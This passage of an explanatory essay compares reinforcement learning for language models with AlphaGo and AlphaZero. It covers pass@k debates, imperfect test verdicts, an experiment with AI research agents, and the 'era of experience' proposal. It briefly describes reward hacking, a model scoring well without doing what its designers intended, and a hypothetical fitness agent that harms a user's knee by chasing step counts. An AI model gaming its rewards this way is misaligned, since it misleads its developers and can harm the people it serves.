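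This is why the "zero" in the names of such systems means less than it did in AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from 2025, was trained without the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), generates its own programming problems and checks the answers by running code. But both started from networks trained on a huge amount of human text. A network with random settings would write gibberish and never earn a reward. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both sides play.

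### Does the training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after training.

Suppose the original model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Training raises A to 90 percent but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A.

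Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, the original model scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained one when each had 128 attempts per problem. The trained models solved almost no problems that the originals couldn't. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved the score at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model find its existing solutions more often, but somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve.

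Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model outperformed the original model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

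Luck probably doesn't explain all of Yue's results. His team read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the original models had solved. For 24 of 25 problems in one set, and five of six in another, at least one solution had correct reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce code that passes every test. But the manual checks covered few problems, and Wen's judge was a fairly small model that could make mistakes.

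*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a later study by a single independent researcher, examined the limit every test places on answer length. It compared 20 trained models with their originals on physics and mathematics problems. When limits were tight, 82 percent of the change in scores came from finishing within them. With more room, the trained models mainly solved problems more reliably. Problems that the original had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5 percent held up when Yang sampled more solutions or read the existing ones.

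All of Yang's original models could already write long chains of reasoning, and several had learned this by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained this way. Some of the "existing" abilities may therefore have come from another model's earlier trial and error.

Experiments with simpler tasks suggest that reinforcement training can teach a model to combine skills. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models learned from chains of three operations. On combinations they hadn't seen, models with reinforcement training were on average about 40 percentage points more accurate than models that had only imitated examples. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement training helped a model handle chains of three or more parts only if it had already seen two-part chains. Otherwise the training brought no improvement, even though the model had every individual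 skill.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. They disagree less about human data, because in all these experiments the training improves a network that already has the basic skills. The language models in these studies learn only from solutions they happen to write, whereas AlphaZero also learned from its search. Most of the models are small by current standards, so training larger models for much longer could have different effects.

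### Verdicts that are sometimes wrong

The rules of Go determine who won, but software tests can reject correct code. Suppose the task is to write a function that rejects invalid dates, and a hidden test requires an error message that isn't in the task description. A correct function with a different message fails. If one task in ten has such a test, a perfect programmer who can't see the tests scores only 90 percent. A higher score would suggest that a model had seen the tests or learned the testers' habits. Training on those tasks would also make correct solutions with other messages less probable whenever an attempt with the expected message passed.

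Tests can make the opposite mistake and accept code that fails in cases they don't cover. Replacing fixed tests with a judgement learned from examples doesn't remove the problem. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that rule-based rewards don't extend well to complex tasks, while learned ones are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

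Research has no test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

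The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. When criticized, they added caveats and narrowed their claims. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

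AI reviewers had found many of the same faults and kept rejecting the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviewers could supply a training signal for research. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Human verdicts are inconsistent too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

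Research also lacks cheap simulation. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. At $3,000 each, the same number of research attempts would cost $132 billion, excluding any payment to experts for grading them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better.

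### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver of the AlphaGo project and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for extending the method far beyond games. They argue that AI developers are running out of useful human data, and that a program can't discover what people don't know by imitating them. They therefore think future agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on real-world measurements. An agent helping someone get fit, for example, could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps.

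AlphaProof supports the argument for fields where a correct verdict is available. Fitness is harder, because the measurements only approximate the goal. An agent could worsen someone's knee injury by raising their step count. Silver and Sutton propose using the user's feedback to adjust which measurements count. That could correct such mistakes, but the verdict would again depend partly on human judgement.

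The other difficulty is speed. A fitness plan may take months to show results, and nobody can return the same person to the same starting condition to try another plan. Simulation would help only if it were accurate, as it is in Go, where the rules determine exactly which position follows each move.

### Programming and freestyle chess

A programmer who works with an AI agent resembles the operator of a freestyle chess team. The agent proposes code much faster than a person could, while the programmer chooses the approach, compares alternatives and decides when to overrule the agent. Knowing where the tools go wrong may matter more than being able to do the work without them, as with the two amateurs who won in 2005.

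The comparison between games and programming works best for tasks with good tests. A program can take over the choice between alternatives by testing them all, and the human contribution could shrink as it did in chess. The comparison works less well when nobody has written down what the software should do. Programmers often have to find out what a customer wants, whereas the rules of chess define winning. Someone will have to do that work even if an agent writes better code than any person.

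In the research experiment, people apparently still had better judgement about which ideas to pursue and when to start again. That could make them useful partners, but the experiment had no human-AI teams, so it can't show whether a team would do better than people or AI alone. A direct test would give the same questions and computing budget to two groups of agents, one working alone and one whose direction a researcher could change once a day. Reviewers would then grade the papers without knowing which group wrote them.
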